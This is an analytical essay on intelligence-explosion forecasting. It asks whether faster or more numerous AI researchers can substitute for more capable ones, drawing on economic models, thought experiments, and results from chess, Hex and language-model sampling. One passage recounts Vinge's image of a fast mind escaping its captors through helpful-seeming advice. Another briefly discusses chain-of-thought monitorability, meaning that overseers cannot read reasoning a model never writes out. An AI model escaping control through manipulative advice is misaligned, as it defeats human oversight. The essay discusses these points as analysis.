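Greenblatt supposes that when AI first takes over AI research, a company can run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. After six tenfold gains, it would have around 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed. Each would be about six standard deviations better than the best human, allowing for the fact that they started slightly below that level. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of four billion human-speed workers, any 200 of whom could combine into one person thinking 200 times as fast.

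The starting speed of 50 already includes some other advantages converted into speed. Greenblatt multiplies a factor of 3 for working around the clock by a factor of 5 for thinking faster. He then counts better coordination as a doubling of speed, and handing easy steps to cheaper models as another. He rounds the product, 60, down to 50.

His prices can be put into Forethought's equation if we also know what ability does to the pace. Davidson has used a figure of 1.5 times the pace for each standard deviation, purely as an illustration. One tenfold gain then comes to this:

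| What the company gains | Amount | Effect on the pace of research | Equal to this many times the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 times | 1.4 times | 3 |
| Speed | 1.25 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 |
| Ability | 1.2 standard deviations | 1.6 times | 5 |
| All of them | | 2.5 times | 22 |

Ability accounts for about half of the effect. The total, a gain of about 2.5-fold, is much lower than the fourfold gain that Forethought's own exchange rate implies. Over six tenfold gains, a factor of 2.5 compounds to about 260 and a factor of four to about 4,000, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

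The estimate of ability is the least secure part of Greenblatt's guess. He compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams that many people take. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute, and its scores were higher by between 0.5 standard deviations (on the SAT) and 1.9 (on a calculus exam). In programming and mathematics contests, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

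Other evidence suggests larger gains. The Go program AlphaGo Zero seems to have gained two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training. Human brain size suggests as many as six, but Greenblatt based that figure on a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ. The newer estimates of 0.24 and 0.19 would reduce it to about five or four. He gives these comparisons less weight because he expects automated research to continue the trend in language models.

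None of this evidence measures research. School leavers differ from one another in different ways than professional scientists do, so a standard deviation on the SAT is not the same unit as one among AI researchers. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes the two. He also has to assume that ability follows a bell curve far beyond any human. His calculation ends with the AIs about 11 standard deviations above the median professional, but he thinks human variation probably ends at seven to nine.

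Greenblatt also considers measuring ability by rank, which gives a smaller improvement. Each tenfold gain would move an AI up twentyfold, as from 200th best to 10th. After six gains, the AIs would be about as good as the best researcher in a million Earths. On a bell curve, that person is only about two standard deviations better than the best researcher on one Earth, while the other scale puts the AIs six above. Greenblatt thinks rank may describe progress better around the level of the best humans but understates it above that level. The best Go programs, for example, would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths.

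He also tries to do without effective compute. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about three standard deviations. If full automation then brought five years' worth of progress in one year, AI would improve by two and a half times that gap, or 7.5 standard deviations. But AI would probably have sped up research before fully automating it. If those two years had therefore contained three years' worth of ordinary progress, the same five years' worth would bring only five standard deviations.

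Companies could use a gain in different ways. Suppose one company releases a model that matches the previous best model's benchmark score at 15% of the cost per task, while another releases a model that costs as much as the previous best but scores five points higher.

If cost reflects computation, a customer can run nearly seven copies of the cheaper model for the price of one copy of the old model. Valuing the more capable model takes more assumptions. If the best score has been rising by 14 points a year while effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year, the growth rate Forethought uses, then five points correspond to about 2.3 times the effective compute, or five copies at Forethought's exchange rate. By this calculation, the two releases would be worth roughly the same to a company short of researchers. The calculation assumes that benchmark scores track research output,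 which is doubtful, and a customer with a problem the old model cannot solve would value the two releases very differently.

### Three imaginary companies

A forecaster can also skip the separate exchange rates and ask directly how much faster a whole workforce would be. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) do this in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by comparing NormalCorp, an AI company of the near future, with a worse company and a better one.

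| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | A normal mixture | All world-class |
| Total computing power | Same | Same | Same |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so it does 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match everything SlowCorp achieved in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that the speed-up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should be at least as large, and their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks automation would barely speed up research has to explain why gaining so much labour would help far less than losing it would hurt.

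Greenblatt and Lifland discuss most of the possible explanations. They made the increase in staff ten times as large as the decrease because larger groups waste more effort. In effect, they use a λ of 0.7 for the decrease and 0.3 for the increase. They also suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one, because people need time to get started on anything and so get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week.

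The difference in ability is harder to balance. SlowCorp loses its best people, whereas everyone at AutomatedCorp is as good as NormalCorp's best. If a few outstanding researchers produce most of the important ideas, losing them hurts more than having thousands of them helps. Copies also add less variety than new employees, but Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem.

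NormalCorp may also have chosen the right balance between staff and chips, much like a wheat farmer who uses the right amount of water. With a hundredth of the water the farmer would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times as much would add little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI companies are in this position. Researchers now use more than ten million times as much computing power as they did twelve years earlier, so no single amount of it was the right balance with staff. Companies also cannot hire employees who think 50 times as fast, at any salary.

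Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and no more capable than our median researchers. NormalCorp would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. If they would be wrong to think that faster researchers couldn't help, we need a specific reason to believe we are right to think so.

One critic replied that the comparison is unfair to SlowCorp because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. To have the same total computing power in a week, SlowCorp would need 625,000 advanced chips per researcher, and it could not finish even one ordinary training run. If researchers had always been this scarce relative to chips, they would have automated far more of their experiments and learned to train models in a day. That SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it is very hard to say by how much. The objection weakens the intuition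 that the argument mostly relies on, although a company that suddenly gained 200,000 fast researchers would also have to change its methods.

The twentyfold guess also implies that ability adds surprisingly little. With Forethought's weight of 0.5 for thinking and Greenblatt and Lifland's allowance for wasted effort, AutomatedCorp's speed and numbers alone make it about 13 times as fast. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 for having only world-class staff. In the *AI 2027* estimates, by contrast, moving from excellent coders to excellent researchers multiplied the pace by more than 80.

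### A separate term for research taste

That disagreement is a reason to model taste separately, as Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project do in the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025. The model calculates how many experiments a company can run from its coding labour and computing power, then multiplies the result by research taste, which determines how much a typical experiment contributes to progress. AI systems can improve at coding and at choosing experiments at different rates.

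In Forethought's model, which treats thinking as a single pool, the exchange rate between taste and copies never changes. Having ten times as many copies doubles the pace, so an improvement in taste that doubles how much is learned from each experiment is worth a tenfold increase in copies. But suppose the chips are nearly fully used, and more copies could increase the number of experiments by only half. The same improvement in taste would still double the pace, which no number of extra copies could do.

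In 1947, the economist Wassily Leontief showed that one number can exactly replace several inputs if and only if the rate at which those inputs substitute for one another doesn't depend on anything outside the group. Speed and copies may come close to meeting this condition when both produce the same kind of work, but taste and copies do not if the value of a copy depends on how many chips are free.

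The AI Futures Model still combines everything into one number, called research effort. This supports the view that a forecast needs only the rate of progress, but not the stronger claim that every gain is equivalent to some number of copies. The model also needs more measurements. A company can count its copies and time their work, but to measure research taste it has to judge experiments that nobody chose to run.

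### How far a local exchange rate reaches

A critic of Forethought's model argued that, within months, the best AI researchers might make advances that no number of humans working in parallel could make in the same time. Davidson agreed that much, and probably most, of the progress would come from more capable minds rather than more or faster copies. Companies would already have so many copies that adding more would help unusually little.

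Davidson replied that the model only has to compare somewhat abler researchers with average ones, and then repeat the step, so it does not need to compare a genius with a crowd. Suppose that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation is as useful as tripling their number, and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation also makes it 1.5 times as fast, the model gives the right pace even after adding literal copies would have stopped helping. The model assumes that ability can be converted into copies and that extra copies keep helping without limit. Davidson described both assumptions as unrealistic, but he hopes they will roughly cancel out.

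This is a good answer to part of the objection. If most of the copies in the model really represent abler minds, the limits on how many researchers can work together do not apply to them directly. But then evidence about large groups of human researchers cannot settle how much those minds contribute. If λ were 0.4 instead of 0.6, extra copies would be less useful, but an abler mind would be as good as before. To keep the effect of ability on the pace the same, Forethought would have to raise its exchange rate from 2 to 3. Lowering λ without changing the rate would use evidence about duplicated work to reduce the estimated contribution of intelligence.

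The remaining assumption is that each step in ability has the same effect as the last. Small departures from this make little difference at first but a large difference later. The table shows how much faster research would go if the first standard deviation of ability multiplied the pace by 1.5 and the benefit of each later one, measured on a logarithmic scale, stayed the same, shrank by a fifth or grew by a fifth.

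| Gain in ability | Each step adds a fifth less | Each step adds the same | Each step adds a fifth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.1 times | 2.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 standard deviations | 3.3 times | 5.1 times | 8.8 times |
| 7 standard deviations | 5 times | 17 times | 190 times |

A local exchange rate is therefore good enough to estimate whether progress speeds up just after automation. But it hardly constrains estimates for a gain of seven standard deviations, which is roughly what Greenblatt expects from six tenfold gains.

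There are arguments that returns to ability fall beyond the human range and arguments that they rise. Greenblatt points out that the best researchers at AI companies seem far more productive than the median, so returns are still high at the top of the human range, but he thinks they could fall steeply soon after it. The critic expected them to rise, because a person who had read and understood the whole internet would approach a field in a way nobody had tried, and might easily make many discoveries that everyone else had missed. Each new AI that was the most capable mind so far could have the same advantage.

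Readers of the Forethought work also complained that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that stating it precisely lets other people put in their own numbers. He accepted that some of the ranges should be wider, especially the one for how far software can improve. People should also vary the exchange rate for ability widely, since plausible values for it give an *r* anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5.

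Davidson suggests that researchers could learn more by comparing the best people in a field with one another rather than with the median. If replacing the tenth-best researcher with the best speeds up a project more than an equal gain in ability lower down, returns to ability are rising near the top of the human range. AI systems will provide a similar test as they pass through that range, if companies record how much each system contributes to research as well as its exam scores.

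## Can speed or numbers make up for a worse design?

Treating a better mind as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones assumes that enough extra speed, or enough extra copies, would eventually do whatever the better mind does. This seems false for some pairs of minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is merely faster than ours and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in more than speed.

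Vinge thought that speed alone could be dangerous. He pictured a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for them. Within a few years of its own time, the prisoner could probably come up with helpful advice that also happened to set it free. But the prisoner in this example starts with human abilities, which a sped-up dog would lack. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

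### Are people past the last threshold?

We can learn little about AI researchers from the dog if people differ from dogs in kind. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that computers can remove the obstacle if it is speed or memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

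The novelist Greg Egan holds a similar view outside his fiction. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that his 1988 home computer could do any calculation that his 2008 one could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that the same is broadly true of minds. Aliens with a billion years' start would know a great deal that we don't, but he thinks we could understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same comparison in *The Singularity Is Far*, and concludes that if a mind were ten thousand times as fast as ours, we could follow events only in extreme slow motion.

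One participant in another online discussion, *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, objects that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the only threshold lay exactly where hominids became able to build a farming civilisation. It would be less of a coincidence if crossing the threshold was what made civilisation possible, because any species that crossed it would start building one soon afterwards. But a species that had only just crossed it might still think very inefficiently.

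Deutsch agrees with Vinge that a new program could transform an animal's mind, but they disagree about whether a comparable step exists above the human level. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody made the necessary changes to its neurons. Patel also asked him whether people who cannot total a bank deposit slip could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases such as brain damage, such people lack software, which they could acquire if they wanted to enough, as his own relatives learned new languages when they had to emigrate.

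If design includes what a mind has learned, then what Deutsch calls software is part of design. His argument therefore implies that people can improve their own design by learning, and that greater speed would let them do it sooner. It does not imply that speed can replace a better design.

### Von Neumann on paper tape

Yudkowsky answers such arguments with the example of someone who simulates von Neumann's brain by hand on paper tape and still doesn't understand linear algebra. The example shows a limit on what the person understands, but not on what the person and the tape can achieve together. If the tape starts with a problem in linear algebra, the correct answer will eventually appear on it. Yudkowsky notes the resemblance to a standard reply to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. The reply is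 that the whole system may understand Chinese even if the man does not. Forecasting research output doesn't require settling that question, because the answers are equally useful either way.

The time required is a more serious difficulty. Yudkowsky uses 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second as a crude estimate of a brain's computing power. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 300 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. Someone working a million times faster would still need about 300 years.

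Somebody also has to write the program, and a person who can't understand linear algebra is unlikely to have worked out how von Neumann's brain was organised. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of computation, raises the same problem about an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but something would first have to set it up to use the notebooks well. In an intelligence explosion, the researchers are trying to find the better design, and being able to run it once they had it doesn't show that they would find it.

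Deutsch expects people to end up understanding the explanation themselves, which is a stronger claim than that they can simulate. A participant in the discussion of his book grants that this might happen if engineers gradually extended a person's brain, but doubts that the extended person could explain the result to the original one. The participant could not have explained the use of group theory in semiconductor physics to their kindergarten self, although a child of that age can learn every symbol manipulation involved.

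Universality is therefore of little use to a forecaster. It suggests that the exchange rate between a better mind and a worse one is finite, but sets no upper limit on it. Forethought's model needs a rate such as four copies for one better mind, and a rate of 10<sup>16</sup> would be useless in practice. This is why Egan's own comparison makes an exception for responding to outside events in real time, which the old computer could not do.

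### Faster machines and better algorithms

Engineers can change a computer's speed and its algorithm separately, so computers allow a cleaner comparison than people do. Suppose a program finds the best selection from *n* items by checking every possible selection. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> selections. A machine a thousand times as fast can check a thousand times as many in the same time, but because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, that adds only about ten items to the largest problem it can handle. A thousand machines sharing the work would also add about ten, and a millionfold increase in speed or in the number of machines would add about twenty.

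Suppose somebody finds a method that needs only *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. In the table, the ordinary machine does a billion steps a second, and checking a selection takes one step.

| Items | Exhaustive search | Exhaustive search, 1,000 times as fast | Better algorithm on the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 1 second | 1 millisecond | 27 microseconds |
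| 50 | 13 days | 19 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 37 years | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years | 1 millisecond |

With ten items, the faster machine is the better purchase. With a hundred, no conceivable increase in speed could match the new algorithm.

Changes this large have happened. One was in methods for arranging data in a tree so that a computer can look things up as quickly as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one whose time grows only as a fixed power of *n*, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one whose time grows only slightly faster than *n*.

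But such changes are not typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, traced the history of 113 families of problem that textbook authors considered important. About 14% had transformative improvements, while nearly half had barely improved. Algorithms improved faster than hardware in only 18% of the families for problems with a thousand data points, and in 43% for problems with a billion. So even for very large problems, faster chips usually contributed more than better algorithms, although the best algorithms made gains that faster chips could not.

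These figures cover exact answers in the worst case, and people often need less. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is an exponential problem, yet programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 they had also found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Neither result came from checking every route faster. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can also be worse in practice. Sherry and Thompson mention a 1990 method for matrix multiplication that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented, because its overheads are so large.

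In AI, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that modern Transformers seemed to be more efficient than early ones by the same factor at every scale. A company without the later refinements could therefore have matched them with a fixed multiple of its computing power.

The comparison with computing is incomplete, because a program that searches exhaustively will keep doing so however fast it runs, whereas Knuth could look for another method. A sped-up researcher who began with exhaustive search might also look for one, so the next question is how likely each attempt is to succeed.

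### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an ordinary researcher solves a certain problem once in every thousand independent tries. If the chance of success in one try is *p*, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At least one success becomes as likely as not when

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.693}{p}$$

which is 693 tries here. A company could run 693 copies at once, or one researcher at 693 times normal speed. Engineers who let a language model try the same problem many times rely on this arithmetic.

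Now compare the ordinary researcher with an abler one who has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a single try.

| Ordinary researcher's chance per try | Ordinary tries needed for an even chance | Ordinary tries needed to match one try by the abler researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 105 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 105,000 |
| Zero | No number is enough | No number is enough |

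One abler researcher can do as much as two ordinary ones on the first problem and about a hundred thousand on the third. A company that measured this ratio on its everyday problems would get about two, and would badly underestimate what better minds could do on its hardest problems.

The calculation assumes that each try is a fresh chance, but copies of one mind may fail for the same reason. Suppose a mind averages one success per thousand tries because it can never solve 90% of the problems and solves the other 10% once in every hundred tries. Running 693 copies would then solve almost all of that 10% and none of the rest, so the overall success rate would be about 10% instead of 50%, and a million copies would do no better. Minds that fail on different problems would help much more. If ten designs could each solve a different random tenth of the problems, together they could solve about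 65%.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose one try in a thousand succeeds, and a reviewer accepts every correct solution but also one in every hundred wrong ones. A thousand tries then produce, on average, one correct solution and about ten wrong ones that pass review. More tries increase both numbers in the same proportion. If only one try in a million succeeds, the reviewer accepts about 10,000 wrong solutions for every right one. The problem almost disappears when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, and is worst when judging an idea takes as much ability as having it.

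Checking matters even more when a problem has several parts. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and each guess at a step has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Finding the solution takes a billion attempts on average if the steps can only be tested together, but 3,000 if each step can be tested separately and kept once it is right. Natural selection also keeps partial successes, which is one reason it could improve hominid brains.

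### When failures teach something

A fast mind can learn from each failure before it tries again. How much this helps depends on what a failure reveals. Suppose one of 1,000 options is right and all are equally likely. Guessing at random takes 693 tries to have an even chance of finding it, and remembering which options have failed only reduces this to 500. But if each wrong guess also reveals whether the answer is higher or lower on the list, ten tries are always enough. One researcher working through ten rounds can then do what would take about a thousand copies guessing at once.

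Learning can also raise the chance of success. Suppose the first try has a one in a million chance and each failure makes the next try 1% more likely to succeed. It then takes about 890 tries to have an even chance of success, instead of 693,000 without learning. This is probably the best reason to expect speed to make up for a weaker start, and it is how Deutsch could be right about people who have enough time.

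However, the 1% gain from each failure depends on the mind. A researcher who learned a tenth as much from each failure would need about 6,500 tries, and one who learned nothing would need 693,000. If the chance of success starts at zero, repeated 1% increases leave it at zero. Vinge's dog would have a thousand years of experience, but it might stop learning anything relevant to algebra after the first few years. For a sped-up AI, the ability to keep learning could therefore matter more than its starting ability.

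### What happens when people have more time

Chess makes it easy to compare thinking time with ability, because a clock limits how long each player can think and a rating measures how well they play. But comparing fast games with slow ones does not show how much it would help to give only one player extra time, because a fast game reduces both players' time equally.

A better test would give the weaker player more time than the stronger one. Suppose each sixfold increase in thinking time adds 100 rating points. A player rated 400 points lower would then need about 1,300 times as long as the opponent to play equally well. If the opponent spends three minutes on a move, the weaker player would need 65 hours. The 100 points are an assumption, and the real requirement could be much smaller or larger. A better design can close such a gap with no extra time. According to a reader's comment on *Interview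 with Greg Egan*, the chess program Rybka played about 400 points better than another program, Chessmaster, on the same hardware.

In 1997, however, a computer did make up for worse judgement with speed. Kasparov considered perhaps two moves a second when he lost narrowly to IBM's Deep Blue. Yudkowsky says the computer considered two billion, though IBM's own figure was about 200 million positions a second. Even on the lower figure, Deep Blue needed to examine about a hundred million times as many positions as Kasparov to match him. The comparison does not hold computing power equal, since billions of neurons may contribute to each of Kasparov's judgements. Later programs improved greatly through better design. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second, about what an ordinary computer can do.

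Extra time can also help some people more than others. Suppose everyone taking an exam gets 50% more time. A student who would have run out of time can now answer the remaining questions, but a student who finished early and lacked the right idea for the hard ones may gain nothing. More time doesn't help on a question that a student has no chance of answering, just as repeated attempts don't help when each one has no chance of success. However, an exam is too short for a student to use the extra time to learn a new subject.

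Deutsch's claim is about years of learning, and everyday experience of such learning is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky points out that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and he thinks some probably never could. Deutsch would say that most of them failed because they didn't want it enough. He gave Patel the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but who Deutsch expects will never want to enough to go through the process of learning it. Either account could explain why someone gives up on linear algebra after two years, and nobody can observe what that person would have done with a million hours.

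### Which research problems fit each argument

The case for speed and numbers is strongest where an ordinary researcher has a real chance of solving the problem and can recognise success. This is true of much AI research. An engineer trying to make a program faster can time it, and someone adjusting the settings of a training run gets a score at the end. Enough attempts will usually find whatever improvements are within reach, and a fast mind can use each result to choose the next attempt. Deutsch and Egan would extend the case to any problem a mind could learn to solve, provided it keeps learning and the time required isn't absurd.

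Vinge's and Yudkowsky's argument applies when none of the copies can form the necessary idea, or when all of them would reject it. For instance, a field might be using a misleading measure of progress, and a million researchers trained to improve that measure might never question it. The argument also applies when success is possible but so rare that the exchange rate becomes enormous. This could be true of an idea that works only in very large training runs, because small experiments would make it look worthless to anyone who didn't understand why it should work.

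It is hard to know which kind an unsolved problem is. If 10,000 independent attempts have failed, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3 in 10,000. It could be one in a million, in which case a large enough population of AI researchers would probably solve the problem without being better designed. It could also be zero, and we couldn't tell which from the failures so far.

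## What AI systems show when speed, copies, size and training are varied

Engineers can let an AI model think for longer, run many copies of it, enlarge it or retrain it, changing one of these at a time to see what helps it solve a problem. Nobody can rerun a mathematician's failed attempt with a larger brain, or a thousand times over. Most of the results come from games, exams and programming tasks, where a computer can score the answer.

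### Chess programs on old and new machines

In 1982 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had his chess program Belle play against versions of itself that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Searching five half-moves ahead instead of four raised the program's rating by 335 points, but searching nine instead of eight raised it by only 120. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%.) Each extra half-move takes roughly five or six times as much computation, so doubling the speed added almost 140 points in the four-to-five range and about 50 in the eight-to-nine range. The gains would probably be smaller against other opponents, because a program that searches slightly further than its twin finds everything the twin finds and a little more.

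Thorstad compared the linear rise in chess ratings with exponential growth in hardware, but Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, notes that chess algorithms improved exponentially too. Separating the effects of hardware and algorithms requires running a program on a machine from another period.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong author hippke slowed down the modern chess program Stockfish 8 to match older computers. At tournament speed on a modern machine, its rating was about 3,400. At the speed of a 1997 desktop computer, it was still about 3,000, well above Kasparov's. hippke estimated that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer in 1997. On this evidence, better design was equivalent to at least a hundredfold increase in computing power.

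The opposite test runs an old program on a newer machine. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated many programs on more than one generation of hardware, and Katja Grace used its ratings in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. Grace's estimates were noisy but consistent with hardware providing about half of that gain.

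A PC from 1994 could have run the better design, but its owners would have struggled to discover it. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having the program play huge numbers of games on volunteers' computers, so finding the improvements took a great deal of computing power, even though running them takes little.

### Training against search in Hex

Chess programs changed in too many ways at once to show what size and training contribute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) kept the algorithm fixed. Jones used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network by having it play against itself and combines it with a search through possible moves. He trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

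When every model searched the same number of positions per move, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 rating points, whether it went into a larger network or a longer training run. A model with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of their games.

Jones then varied the amount of search. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, so a tenfold increase in search was worth about 425 points. Over this range, thinking for longer was almost as good as being better trained, but the search had to be repeated at every move, whereas training is done once. The rating of any one network also levelled off once its search was large enough, and training could not replace any more search once the program was looking at a single position.

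Jones noticed that the odds matched those of a simple game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. If Hex worked like this, a better-trained network would be equivalent to an ordinary one with more tries, which is what forecasters assume when they count ability in copies. Jones thinks the match may be a coincidence. He also found no sudden jump at which a model seemed to acquire a key insight, though he says this could be peculiar to a game with such simple rules. Hex is also a weak test of whether some minds can do things that others never could, because his best models reached perfect play and could not improve further.

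*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, grew smoothly as a power of training computation, with a similar exponent in both. The benefit of a larger network depended on how long it trained, and stabilised only in long runs. A company that enlarges a model without training it for longer may therefore not get the full benefit of the larger size.

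### Longer reasoning

Language models think for longer by writing out more steps before they answer. Varying the number of steps is the closest available test of speed, since a faster model could write more steps in the same amount of clock time.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a model keep working by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, without changing anything else about the model. Its score on 30 difficult competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, and then levelled off.

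Training made a much larger difference. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a similar set, while o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 had better training and also thought for longer. These effects are hard to separate because the training made the longer thinking useful.

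An error at any step can also spoil a long chain of reasoning. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking something through a series of fixed steps. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. A model that made errors at a constant rate and got half of the 25-step problems right would have an error rate of 2.7% per step and get a quarter of the 50-step problems right. Accuracy falls faster in Yiu's fitted curve because errors become more frequent as the chain grows. If that effect accounted for all of the errors, only 6% of the 50-step answers would be right.

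Making such a model write faster would produce the same wrong answer sooner. Letting the models use tools raised their scores on one test from 17–42% with written reasoning alone to 76–94%. Yiu attributes the limit on the models' performance to their architecture, and further training on ideal examples improved the scores by less than three percentage points. The speed argument holds only if a mind can complete a long chain of thought, and how long a chain it can complete depends on its design and tools.

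Better models also need fewer written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to the architecture helped too. OpenAI's concern is safety, since people can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

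The finding also affects how we count speed. If one model needs a thousand words of reasoning to reach an answer and its successor needs none, the successor finishes much sooner on the same chips. It looks faster to a user, but the gain came from pretraining and could reflect a larger network, better data or a better algorithm, any of which can improve text prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the same link and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its work through the same layers several times before producing each word, so it does more steps in sequence without having more parameters. It is therefore hard to say whether looping makes a mind larger, better designed or able to think for longer.

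### Many attempts at the same problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested the simplest use of copies in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They ran the same model on the same problem up to 10,000 times, without letting the attempts communicate, and measured how often at least one attempt succeeded. On a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%.

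After 250 attempts per bug, DeepSeek had still not fixed 44% of the bugs. If they had all been equally hard, it would have fixed practically all of them. Their difficulty therefore varied enormously, and for many, its chance of success per attempt must have been well below 1%. More attempts kept helping, but each further gain required multiplying the number of attempts.

The benefit of running more copies depended on the model and the task. Five attempts by DeepSeek fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. On a set of programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, but the older Pythia models solved none even with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. The same models improved greatly with repeated attempts at mathematics, so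 their failure at programming was specific to what they had learned.

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. A computer can check a program by running its tests, but it cannot always tell which answer to a mathematics problem is right. When Brown and colleagues chose the answer by majority vote or with a model trained to judge answers, the benefit of more attempts levelled off after a few hundred, even though one of the other attempts was often correct.

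In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. For these models, training mostly raised the success rate on problems the originals could already sometimes solve, and many copies of an original model could replace the trained one.

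However, Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer in *ProRL* (2025) and found it could solve some problems that the original model failed however many times it tried. Whether training is equivalent to some number of copies therefore depends on how much training the model gets. A constant exchange rate between training and copies might look reliable in a short experiment but fail in a longer one.

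### More thinking or a better model for the same money

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared making a model larger with giving it more time, a choice that a company with a fixed budget faces. They let a model from Google's PaLM 2 family spend extra computation on competition mathematics, either by revising its answer repeatedly or by making many attempts for a trained judge model to rank. They compared it with a model about 14 times as large that answered once, and matched the total computation for training and use.

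The smaller model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems the larger model did better, and more thinking helped the smaller one very little. For easy problems, the best use of the extra time was to revise one answer repeatedly. For harder ones, a mixture of revision and fresh starts worked better, presumably because revising an answer doesn't help if its approach cannot work.

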